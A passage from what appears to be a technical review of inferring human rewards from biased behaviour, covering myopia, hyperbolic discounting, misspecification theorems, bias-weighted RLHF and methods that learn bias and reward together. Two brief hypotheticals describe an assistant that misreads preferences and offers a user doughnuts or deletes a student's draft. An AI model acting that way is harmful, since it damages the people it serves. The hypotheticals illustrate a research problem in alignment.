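| 0.9 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.68 |

The observer who assumes 0.9 began with a probability of 0.5 and would have done better to ignore the student. Each further evening of watching roughly halves the odds this observer gives to the truth. But an observer who knows that the student is myopic, and guesses 0.4 when the true figure is 0.3, does almost as well as one who knows the exact figure.

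### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

Chan and colleagues found both effects in a much wider set of simulations. They used simulated people because an experimenter can't assign biases to real people or observe their true rewards. Asking people for their rewards wouldn't reveal them reliably, since interpreting the answers also requires a theory of their biases.

Each simulated person solves the MDP by repeating the Bellman update, with one part of it changed:

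| Part of the update | What replaces it | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | An average that favours better actions | Random error |
| Transition probabilities | Distorted probabilities | Illusion of control, optimism or pessimism |
| Immediate reward r | log(1 + r) for gains, −c log(1 + \|r\|) for losses | Loss aversion, insensitivity to scale |
| Sum of present and future reward | The larger of the present reward and a weighted average of present and future | Judging an experience by its peak |
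| Discounting | A lower γ, a horizon of h steps, or a hyperbolic recursion | Myopia, hyperbolic discounting |

The hyperbolic recursion is Alexander and Brown's simplest one, which can't produce preference reversals, so these experiments don't cover people who abandon their plans.

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, where each action could lead to either of two next states. Three states had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, which gave 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so any error came from the behaviour or the assumed planner rather than the algorithm. The researchers scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it finally gave the true reward function. If all 64 reward functions are equally likely at the start, an observer who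 learns nothing has a log loss of 4.16.

When the observer treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with α = 10, inference became much worse, and sometimes worse than keeping the prior. This loss was far larger than the differences between biases that the observer modelled correctly. With α = 10, an action worth 0.5 less than the best one should be about 150 times rarer, so a person who regularly makes that mistake seems to provide overwhelming evidence for a different reward.

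The researchers also tested observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength. In many cases, these observers did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even observers who confused the two kinds of myopia, a low γ and a short horizon, did better than those who assumed no myopia. This is encouraging because modellers are more likely to know that people are short-sighted than how short-sighted they are.

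### When a bias reveals more than good planning

Chan and colleagues found that when the observer had the correct model, every bias except the distorted perception of gains and losses revealed more about the reward, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. They had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. With 30 steps of behaviour, the most informative people were optimists with ω = 3.16, followed by people with an illusion of control (n = 0.1) and Boltzmann-rational people with α = 10. The comparison favours the biases somewhat, because it uses the best strength of each one.

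A perfect planner often does the same thing under many different rewards. Suppose someone can take an option worth 1, 2 or 3, or leave it and get nothing. A rational person always takes it, so their choice doesn't show which of the three values is right. A Boltzmann-rational person with α = 1 takes it 73, 88 or 95 per cent of the time, so an observer can infer the value from the frequency. Chan and colleagues prove that this difference in information can be arbitrarily large when the observer knows α.

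Systematic biases can also help an observer infer rewards. Chan and colleagues built a 5 × 5 grid with icy squares, where a walker slips sideways a fifth of the time, and holes that carry a penalty of 10. In one layout, a reward of 4 lies beyond a hole, and a smaller reward, worth either 1 or nothing, is closer. A rational walker makes a detour to the 4 in either case. A walker who looks only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1, so an observer can tell from this walker's route whether it has any value.

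In the same grid, a walker who looks at most four steps ahead can't see the distant reward and heads for the near one. An observer who wrongly assumes the walker is far-sighted but noisy will conclude that the distant reward can't be much larger than the near one.

In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane between two slower cars. The observer had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on keeping up speed:

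| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 |

Drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their weights, so the observer learned almost nothing. With the shorter horizons, drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake. The figures fit a division of the four weights into two groups, split two and two at a horizon of 3 and three and one at a horizon of 5.

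Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act myopically when demonstrating tasks to a robot. However, they accept that the robot can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one only if it has a precise model of the bias. Knowing only the type of bias still limits the error in the inferred rewards.

### When small errors stay small

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one result that suggests it does and one that suggests it doesn't. They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's policy, which is the average of log(p/q), where p is the probability that the person takes an action and q is the probability the model gives it. They measure the reward's error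 by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

Their negative result applies to any MDP with continuous actions. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose inferred reward has more than half the largest possible squared error.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ is near 0 if the person likes low numbers and near 1 if they like high ones. Suppose someone's θ is near 0, but in a tiny interval next to 1 the probability density of their choices is a billion times higher than the observer's model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, the person will hardly ever pick a number from it, so the model is almost right. But if the only recorded choice happens to come from that interval, the observer will infer that θ is near 1.

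Hong and colleagues point out that this person is deliberately constructed to mislead the observer at exactly the recorded actions. The recorded choice is "most likely" only in that it has the highest probability density, and real data from this person would almost never include it.

Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, this means that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. Under this assumption,

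expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence in the states the person visits

The bound can be very loose. For the person who takes or leaves an option worth θ, c is 0.045 if θ ranges from 0 to 3, so the bound is 44 times the divergence. If θ ranges from 0 to 10, the bound is about 44,000 times the divergence. The assumption can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid where going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

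They also bound the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor:

divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, this bound allows a divergence of 3.6. The divergence would be about that large if the person always took an action to which the model gives a probability just below 3 per cent. A similar bound holds for wrong beliefs about the dynamics, with the divergence at most proportional to the error in the probabilities.

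Errors were much smaller in their experiments than these bounds allow. In three gridworlds, the observer inferred the value of a distant goal from people who underestimated the risk of slipping or discounted too steeply. In Lunar Lander, the game from Reddy and colleagues' study, the observer inferred where a player who misjudged the thrusters or was still learning was trying to land. In every case, the error in the inferred reward was small when the model differed only slightly from the person.

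Hong and colleagues then collected Lunar Lander games from 10 people and trained a single policy to imitate them. The players tended to compensate too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers gave the observer a series of models of the player, starting with a near-optimal one and mixing in increasing amounts of the imitated human policy. The error in the inferred landing place fell as the share of the human policy rose, and there was no sign that a small remaining error in the model could make the inference badly wrong.

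This is weaker evidence than a test on real people might suggest. The last model in the series is the human policy itself, so success there is guaranteed. A researcher who adds one bias at a time to a model won't usually move straight towards the truth in this way. The observer also had to infer only one number.

### A discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9

Skalse and Abate reach much more pessimistic conclusions by allowing any reward function. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they ask which wrong models of a person still lead to a reward with the right optimal policies. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality succeeds if the person takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often. To rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about α. An observer who assumes perfect optimisation succeeds only if that model is exactly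 right.

This makes the difference between noise and bias precise. The gym member who discounts hyperbolically usually goes home when a patient person would exercise, so an observer who assumes these choices are random errors will be wrong even about which policy is best.

Skalse and Abate also show that the standard models don't tolerate any error in the discount factor or the dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, as they had earlier presumed it would. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, 0.5 means that they are roughly unrelated, and 1 means that their rankings are opposite. In any environment where actions affect what happens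 next, even the smallest error in the discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

The reason is potential shaping, which cancels out only at the discount factor it was built for. If a person discounts with γ = 0.9, adding 0.9x to the reward for the first step of a route and subtracting x from the reward for the second does not change their behaviour. But if the observer assumes γ = 0.89, the same change raises the value of the route by 0.01x, which is 10 if x is 1,000. People with the original reward behave identically to people with the altered one, so the observer reaches the same conclusion about both. If the two rewards rank policies in nearly opposite ways at γ = 0.89, the observer must be badly wrong about at least one group's reward.

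A similar argument works for the dynamics. Skalse and Abate imagine a grid where a person who tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One possible reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight and 2 for each diagonal. Trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, so an observer can't tell them apart from the person's behaviour. But if the observer thinks that trying to go right always moves the person straight right, it is worth 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

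Small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead to serious errors in the inferred reward, even if the observer has the right discount factor and dynamics. Someone who slightly prefers A to B behaves almost like someone who slightly prefers B to A. Excluding people with very small rewards doesn't help, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out and leave only a weak preference.

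### Where the two sides disagree

These theorems don't contradict each other. Potential shaping changes the reward but not the person's behaviour, so the curve in Hong and colleagues' assumption is flat in that direction and c can't be positive. They also assume that only one reward fits the data best, and their experiments have a single unknown, such as the value of a goal. This rules out two large changes that cancel out.

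Skalse and Abate criticise both assumptions and also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing any preference, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but rank everything in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues recognise that better measures exist. They also say that some environments would amplify even small reward errors, so they don't try to bound the performance of a policy trained on the inferred reward.

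Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will give better rewards in practice, while Skalse and Abate warn that reliable inference about real people's preferences may be prohibitively difficult. Which view holds depends on how much the modeller already knows about the reward. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, if the modeller can rule out any x above 10, the route's value can shift by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, provided the true reward is still among them.

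The optimistic results are therefore the better guide for a task with a few unknown quantities and a nearly correct model. They are less reassuring when the bias is large. If the person's γ is 0.3 and the observer assumes 0.9, the same limit on x allows a shift of 6. When the reward is a neural network flexible enough to represent almost any reward function, the modeller can't easily impose such a limit.

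### Raters who judge only what they see

Such networks are common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on paired comparisons like those described earlier. A reward model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Researchers first developed RLHF for robots and games, where raters compare short clips of behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that nearly all of this work assumes raters add up the rewards within each clip and ignore where it ends. Under that assumption, raters would prefer a clip of a car about to hit a wall to one of a car that has just escaped with a scrape, because the first clip ends before the crash. Knox and colleagues propose that raters instead judge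 a clip by its regret, the total value lost by not taking the best available actions. In their experiments, this model predicted people's choices better than the standard one and led to policies that better matched people's interests.

Regret accounts for rewards that come after the clip, but it assumes that the rater recognises the best action and discounts as the model does. Suppose a hyperbolic rater compares a clip of a gym member exercising with one of the member going home, and judges both as if standing at the gym door. Exercising is worth −1 to this rater, so with α = 1 the rater prefers it 27 per cent of the time. A reward model based only on the clip infers a reward of −1 for exercising, when the true reward is −16. A model that uses regret, with γ = 0.9 and the correct benefit of 30, infers −28, the same wrong number as in the exponential copy of the gym member.

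Raters of language models usually compare whole answers, so the problem takes a different form. The reward model gives each answer a single score, which can reflect an answer's later consequences only if raters consider them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that raters may neglect long-term effects and discount hyperbolically, and that standard training treats every judgement as equally reliable, because it uses the Bradley–Terry model with a single α. Horter and colleagues instead give each comparison its own α:

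α = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ determines when a choice starts to lose weight, and k determines how abruptly. D depends on the answer the rater chose, so a rater who avoids a well-known bias keeps full weight.

Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. CogBias has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, and BRU has 205 questions covering eight. The researchers turned each question into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated raters by labelling the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune a small language model, Mistral-7B.

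| Share of correct answers | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with the same α for every comparison | about 2% | 9–10% |
| Fine-tuned with α set for each comparison | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The original model scored 42.4 per cent on CogBias, while the new method scored 53.5 per cent even with five biased labels for every correct one. On BRU, the new method scored 8.3 points higher than the original model, but the difference was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions. Performance on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed.

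Every fixed value of α the researchers tried, from 0.1 to 1, failed, as Skalse and Abate's result about α would suggest. Using the same wrong α for everyone changes the scale of the rewards but not their order. Varying α works because it lets a minority of labels outweigh the majority. With three biased labels and one correct one, the best-fitting reward ranks the correct answer higher only if the correct label's α is more than three times that of each biased label.

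The outcome therefore depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. On CogBias, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82 per cent of pairs. For the 21 biases where its accuracy was above 85 per cent, the method raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed α. For the four where its accuracy was below 55 per cent, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where it was systematically wrong.

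The method discards biased judgements without learning from them. Because α is always positive, it can at most treat a choice as uninformative. It can't represent a rater who usually chooses the worse answer because of a bias, whereas Xing's model of limited attention can, through its default tendency. The method therefore also loses the extra information that Chan and colleagues found in correctly modelled biases.

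Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but defend their method on the grounds that it is limited to well-documented errors of reasoning. That defence is harder to apply to discounting. All eight biases in BRU have a correct answer, but a rater who prefers a quick fix to an explanation that would save time next month may be present-biased or may have a deadline today.

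## Methods that infer the bias together with the reward

An observer who suspects a bias can model it and try to infer both its strength and the person's reward from the same behaviour, rather than only giving less weight to the judgements it affects. Every such method has to assume something about the person that the behaviour can't confirm, because of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

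### Two diners and a doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person by five unknowns: their rewards, their beliefs about the world, the strength k of their hyperbolic discounting, the coefficient α in the Boltzmann rule, and their type. The person may be naive, sophisticated or someone who doesn't discount at all. The expected utility of action a, seen from d steps away, is

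EU(s,a,d) = U(s,a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′,a′,d+1)

where U is the reward and a′ is the next action. The person always acts with d = 0. To predict a′, a naive person uses delay d + 1, while a sophisticated one resets the delay to 0. Unlike Skalse and Abate's sophisticated agent, this one also foresees its own random slips.

The method starts with uniform probabilities over a grid of values for the unknowns, calculates how likely the observed actions are under each combination of values, and then applies Bayes' rule. Evans and colleagues wrote the simulated person as a short program in a language that carries out this inference automatically, so adding another bias means changing only that program.

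Their main example has two people, Alice and Beth, looking for lunch on a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Alice takes the shortest route to the café but goes into the farther of the two doughnut shops, which is on the way. This is an odd choice whatever she likes, because if she preferred doughnuts she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she preferred the café she would have kept walking. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shops and eats at the café.

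Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 can explain both walks. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 and a café meal 19. The nearer doughnut shop is 5 steps away and the farther one 6, while the café is 8 steps away by the short route and 10 by the detour. (Evans and colleagues divide the value of each meal into an immediate and a delayed part, so that some meals can be especially tempting at close range.)

| | Nearer doughnut shop | Farther doughnut shop | Café, short route | Café, detour |
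|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/6 = 1.67 | 10/7 = 1.43 | 19/9 = 2.11 | 19/11 = 1.73 |
| After five steps on the short route | | 10/2 = 5 | 19/4 = 4.75 | |

Alice is naive, so she sets off for the café by the short route but gives in when the doughnuts are one step away. Beth is sophisticated and knows that the short route would end in a doughnut worth 1.43, so she takes the detour.

Working backwards, the observer can infer from Alice's walk that she values the café meal at between 15 and 20, if a doughnut is worth 10, k is 1 and the choices contain no noise. If she valued the meal at less than 15, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and if she valued it at more than 20, she would have resisted the farther one. Beth's detour narrows the range to between 18.3 and 20. A program that doesn't allow for changing preferences has to treat Alice's last turn as a random mistake.

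False beliefs could also explain these choices. Alice may not have known that the nearer shop was open. Beth may have been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The program considers these possibilities jointly, so the probability it assigns to Beth liking noodles rises with the probability that she thought the noodle shop was open.

In a third example, the program is given three choices by one person, who eats doughnuts twice and once takes Beth's detour to the café. It gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, because a doughnut lover would have had no reason to take the detour. The probability is higher if the program's prior makes very noisy choices less likely. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts.

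Evans and colleagues had no true preferences to compare with these answers, since the diners were invented. They asked people to judge the same behaviour instead:

- **Known beliefs.** 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's walk after two earlier walks that suggested a liking for the café. They knew that the diner had accurate information. Of four possible explanations, they rated temptation the most plausible, with Alice giving in to it and Beth avoiding it.
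- **Unknown beliefs.** Another 71 people saw one of the walks without any background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model also favoured these explanations, because temptation fits only a narrow range of values.
- **Three meals.** 50 people saw the person who chose doughnuts twice and the café once, and 54 per cent of them thought the person preferred the café.

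The first result is the clearest, although the background information had already ruled out some of the alternatives. In the second experiment, the model and the participants agreed on the three most common of four categories, but the fourth was "other". In the third, the 95 per cent interval runs from 47 to 61 per cent, so it includes an even split. The experiments support the claim that people allow for temptation when they judge what others want. They can't show that people or the program judge correctly, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

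### Temptation as a second set of preferences

*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (2019) gives each person two reward functions instead of one: an impulsive one, r₁, and a considered one, r₂. Each has its own exponential discount factor, with γ₁ below γ₂. The names come from the psychological theory that a fast, automatic system 1 and a slow, deliberate system 2 jointly produce decisions. The person maximises the considered reward minus the effort of self-control:

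value of a = r₂(a) − ψ × [r₁(a*) − r₁(a)]

where a* is the most tempting action and ψ is the cost of giving up one unit of impulsive reward.

Suppose a doughnut has an impulsive reward of 1 and a considered reward of −1, while a kale smoothie has 0 and 1. For a snack now, the doughnut is worth −1 and the smoothie 1 − ψ, where ψ is the weight on temptation, so the person chooses the smoothie if ψ is at most 2. For a snack tomorrow, the impulsive reward is discounted by γ₁ and the considered reward by γ₂, which raises the limit on ψ to 2γ₂/γ₁ if γ₁ is smaller. With γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99, the limit is 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 therefore chooses the smoothie for tomorrow but the doughnut for today, although both discount factors are exponential.

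In a sequence of decisions, the cost of self-control depends on what the person expects to do later. The naive version of the model calculates each cost as if the person will give in at every later step, while the sophisticated version uses what the person will actually do. On a grid with a doughnut and a smoothie, the sophisticated person passes one step away from the doughnut, while the naive person stays much further away.

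The naive version also reduces to ordinary planning with a single reward,

r₂(s,a) − ψ × [V₁(s) − Q₁(s,a)]

where V₁ and Q₁ are the values for someone who always follows the impulsive reward. Those values depend on the dynamics, so the modeller has to recalculate this reward whenever the environment changes, as with the modal reward for the gym contract.

The paper then tests inference on simulated people, with 50 walks from each starting square. Standard IRL infers that they like doughnuts, because they eat one whenever they start close to it. An assistant that relied on this result would offer them doughnuts and make them worse off by their considered reward. With the correct two-system model, only the inferred impulsive reward favours doughnuts. Applying the naive model to sophisticated people also gives a wrong inference, although the opposite mistake still gives the right order of preferences.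 Giving the program the true discount factors made these tests easier, but methods that improve a guess in small steps still found very poor solutions, so the paper had to use a slower global search.

The paper presents the two-system model's clear standard of welfare as an advantage over hyperbolic models, in which someone has to decide whether the earlier or the later self should count. But the standard is clear only if we assume that the considered reward is the person's true interest. Choices can't confirm this assumption, and someone who thinks that enjoying a doughnut is part of a good life would reject it.

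### Learning the planner from data

Both methods can find only biases that their designers thought of. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A program that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and an assistant might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

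Shah and colleagues train a neural network to act as the planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Its layers repeat a calculation similar to the Bellman update, but the network learns the details from behaviour. Once the network predicts the demonstrator's choices, the researchers can hold its weights fixed and adjust the reward until its policy matches the observed one.

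To separate the planner from the reward, Shah and colleagues assume that the person plans in the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks. They combine this with either of two further assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** Algorithm 1 trains the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then infers the rewards in 1,000 more.
- **The person is close to optimal.** Algorithm 2 knows none of the rewards. It first trains the planner to copy 7,000 simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

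They tested both on 14 × 14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The simulated demonstrators were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident (overestimating the chance of the most likely outcome) or underconfident (underestimating it). Each had a version that always took its preferred action and a noisy Boltzmann version. The researchers scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

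| Average percentage of the maximum reward | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimality | 87 | 47 | 67.0 |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann rationality | 75 | 85 | 79.7 |
| Algorithm 1, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 89.5 |
| Algorithm 2, no rewards known | 87 | 86 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 96 | 48 | 71.9 |

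Learning the planner gives the best average scores, but mostly because it removes the need to guess whether the demonstrator is noisy. Without noise, it did no better than assuming optimality. With noise, Algorithm 1 scored about 99 per cent for hyperbolic discounters, while the Boltzmann assumption scored 77 per cent for naive ones and 75 per cent for sophisticated ones. Algorithm 2, which was given no rewards, scored 76 and 77 per cent respectively, almost no improvement on the Boltzmann assumption.

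The network's own errors often lowered the score more than the demonstrators' bias did. An exact planner that wrongly assumed noise-free naive demonstrators were near-optimal scored 96 per cent of the maximum, while Algorithm 1 scored 91. An agent can also score well by finding the best square and staying there, even if it is wrong about the other six.

When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on optimal agents, Algorithm 2 earned only 2.6 per cent, yet this version predicted behaviour best. After the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72 per cent of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the full algorithm. Its planner and reward together predicted actions well, but the reward alone was useless for helping the demonstrator. Good predictions in new settings are therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right reward.

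Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for now, observers need a method between assuming a fixed planner and learning the planner entirely from data. Their experiment made learning easier than it would be with people, who rarely provide 8,000 demonstrations and may have different biases in different tasks.

### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) allows the planning horizon to vary between situations. Its method, SC-AIRL, builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains two networks against each other. One learns to distinguish the person's actions from a simulated agent's, and supplies a reward that is higher for actions typical of the person. The other controls the agent and learns to collect that reward. SC-AIRL trains four agents on one shared reward,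 each with a different depth h, the number of steps of future reward that its training counts explicitly. It then freezes the agents and fits a "router", a network that gives each depth a probability in each state. The final prediction is the average of the four policies, weighted by those probabilities.

Lowering γ can't reproduce a short horizon. With h = 3 and γ = 0.9, the weights on successive rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.81, and 0 for every later reward. Exponential weights never reach 0 unless γ is 0, which would also remove the second and third rewards. The difference affects choices between a reward of 1 now and a larger one later. If the larger reward is 3 and arrives in two steps, a person with the short horizon values it at 2.43 and waits, while a person with γ = 0.3 and no horizon limit values it at 0.27 and takes the 1. If the larger reward is 1,000 and arrives in five steps, the person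 with γ = 0.3 values it at 2.43 and waits, while the person with the short horizon gives it no weight and takes the 1.

SC-AIRL's agents take some account of what lies more than h steps ahead, because each also learns an estimate of the value beyond that point. Kim and colleagues point out that if this estimate were exact, changing h would not, on average, change how the agent judges its actions. So h measures how much training relies on explicit rewards rather than that estimate, and is only a rough guide to how far ahead a real person looks.

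Kim and colleagues fitted the model separately to each person in two computer games. In one, 52 people crossed roads on foot within a 30-second limit. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. Depths ranged from 2 to 10 steps in the first game and from 12 to 24 in the second, where 24 steps last 4.8 seconds. The researchers kept some maps and traffic scenarios out of training and counted how often the model's most likely action there was the one the person took. This measure is called top-1 accuracy:

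| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Four depths, weights fixed during each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Four depths, weights that change with the state (SC-AIRL) | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, with no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

SC-AIRL was clearly better than standard AIRL, but a single fixed depth accounted for most of the improvement in the road-crossing game. Changing the weights from state to state added 3 percentage points there and about 4 on the highway. Direct imitation did better than SC-AIRL in both games. On the highway, people left the controls alone in 79.4 per cent of the held-out steps, so a program that always predicted this would also beat SC-AIRL.

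The new planner had little effect on the inferred reward. On average, SC-AIRL's rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 with standard AIRL's in the road-crossing game and 0.86 on the highway, only slightly lower than the correlations between repeated runs of SC-AIRL (0.80 and 0.87). The researchers also trained the agents with some rewards set by hand, such as a penalty for collisions, so the agents' behaviour didn't depend on the inferred reward alone. Kim and colleagues don't claim to have found people's true rewards, and they don't use the inferred ones in other environments.

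They also compared the inferred depths with questionnaire answers. In the road-crossing game, people whose depth varied more between states reported less anxiety (correlation −0.295, p = 0.033). This evidence is fragile, because the correlation weakens to −0.225 (p = 0.108) after controlling for how well people played, and to −0.082 (p = 0.565) with the version of the router that best predicts new behaviour. A similar correlation can also arise in simulations where a person's depth never depends on the state.

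The result for impulsivity depends on the game. On the highway, people who reported more impulsive actions increased their planning depth more when a car was close ahead (correlation 0.290, p = 0.048, or 0.423, p = 0.003, after controlling for performance). In the road-crossing game, the correlation was negative and not significant (−0.175, p = 0.214). People generally planned less deeply near cars when crossing on foot and more deeply on the highway, so Kim and colleagues suggest that impulsive people make the same adjustment as everyone else but exaggerate it. That is possible, but the highway measure was unstable. When the researchers retrained the model, the rankings of people from different runs had a correlation of only about 0.2.

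### What a driver notices

People can also plan badly because they leave something out. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who pays attention to only some of the objects on the road and plans perfectly as if the others weren't there. The driver picks a set of objects C with probability proportional to

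exp(value of the resulting plan − number of objects in C + Σ λᵢ × number of objects of type i in C)

The value is the reward the plan would earn on the real road, with every object present. A negative λ represents a bias towards ignoring that type of object.

Suppose noticing a patch of ice would improve the driver's plan by 5. Attention subtracts 1 and the driver's λ of −10 for ice subtracts another 10, so the net score is −6 and the driver notices the patch with probability 0.002. If noticing it would improve the plan by 20, the net score is 9 and the driver almost certainly notices it. The model therefore differs from a fixed false belief that ice is safe, because the same driver can overlook a harmless patch and avoid a dangerous one.

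The program infers the biases by going through every set of objects the driver might have noticed and finding the values of λ that make the observed driving most likely. The method takes the reward as known, as do Reddy and colleagues' inverse soft Q-learning and Schultheis and colleagues' estimation of discounting.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid, with 125 drives each. They recovered the biases about ice and traffic cones well, but not the bias about parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried a penalty of 100 and ended the drive, so drivers had good reason to notice parked cars whatever their bias, and their behaviour provided little evidence of that bias.

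The researchers also tested whether a reward could explain the same behaviour. They simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice and drove over two patches about equally often. They then gave an IRL program the true rewards and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the discount factor and the amount of random error. In the best fit, the driver was much more erratic, sometimes failed to reach its destination, and mostly avoided the second patch. This shows that a simple and natural reward can fail even in one fixed environment. It doesn't contradict the constructions that reproduce any policy, because those allow a separate reward for every state and action, and this program could add only a few bonuses.

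A second experiment used ten real traffic scenes from a dataset published by the self-driving car company Waymo. The simulated drivers noticed only one other vehicle in each scene, and their three biases concerned how it was moving relative to their own car. The program reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 drives each, or about 12 minutes of driving. The simulated drivers kept the same simplified picture of the scene for the whole drive, whereas real drivers shift their attention as they go.

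### Choosing between the methods

The five methods make different assumptions to separate a person's reward from their bias, and two of them don't fully attempt it:

| Method | Main assumptions | What it infers | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | A short list of possible biases, with prior probabilities | Rewards, beliefs, discounting, noise and type | Invented diners, whom 241 people also judged |
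| Two-system model | Two reward functions with known discount factors | Both reward functions | Simulated people |
| Shah and colleagues | The same planner in similar tasks, plus near-optimality or some known rewards | The planner and the rewards | Simulated people |
| Kim and colleagues | One reward and four possible depths | A reward and the depth in each state | 99 people, with no check on the reward |
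| Banerjee and colleagues | Known rewards and a list of attentional biases | The strength of each bias | Simulated drivers |

Evans and colleagues' approach is the most useful starting point for someone who has a good idea of which bias is present. It also shows how uncertain the answer is. Chan and colleagues found that knowing the type of bias helps even when its strength is unknown, which supports this choice, although their evidence also comes from simulations. The approach requires a lot of computation in large environments, because the program has to solve the planning problem again for every combination of unknowns. A learned planner makes more sense when a modeller has many similar tasks with known rewards.

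All five methods also assume that practice doesn't change how the person plans. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* drops this assumption. The assumption is doubtful even for Kim and colleagues' road-crossing game, which people played for 40 minutes after a short practice.

None of these studies checked an inferred reward against the known reward of a real person. Researchers could get closer by paying people to reach particular targets and testing whether the program can identify those targets without being told them. To test the inferred bias, Kim and colleagues suggest putting the same person under time pressure. This should reduce the inferred depth if that depth measures foresight, and it should leave the inferred reward unchanged, since hurrying people doesn't change what they are paid for.

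## Imitating biased behaviour without a reward function

A modeller who only wants to predict what people will do can leave out the reward function. Imitation learning trains a policy directly on demonstrations, which record the states people were in and the actions they took. Training maximises the sum of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. This method needs no discount function, model of the person's beliefs or Bellman equation, so a naive gym member is as easy to imitate as a rational one.

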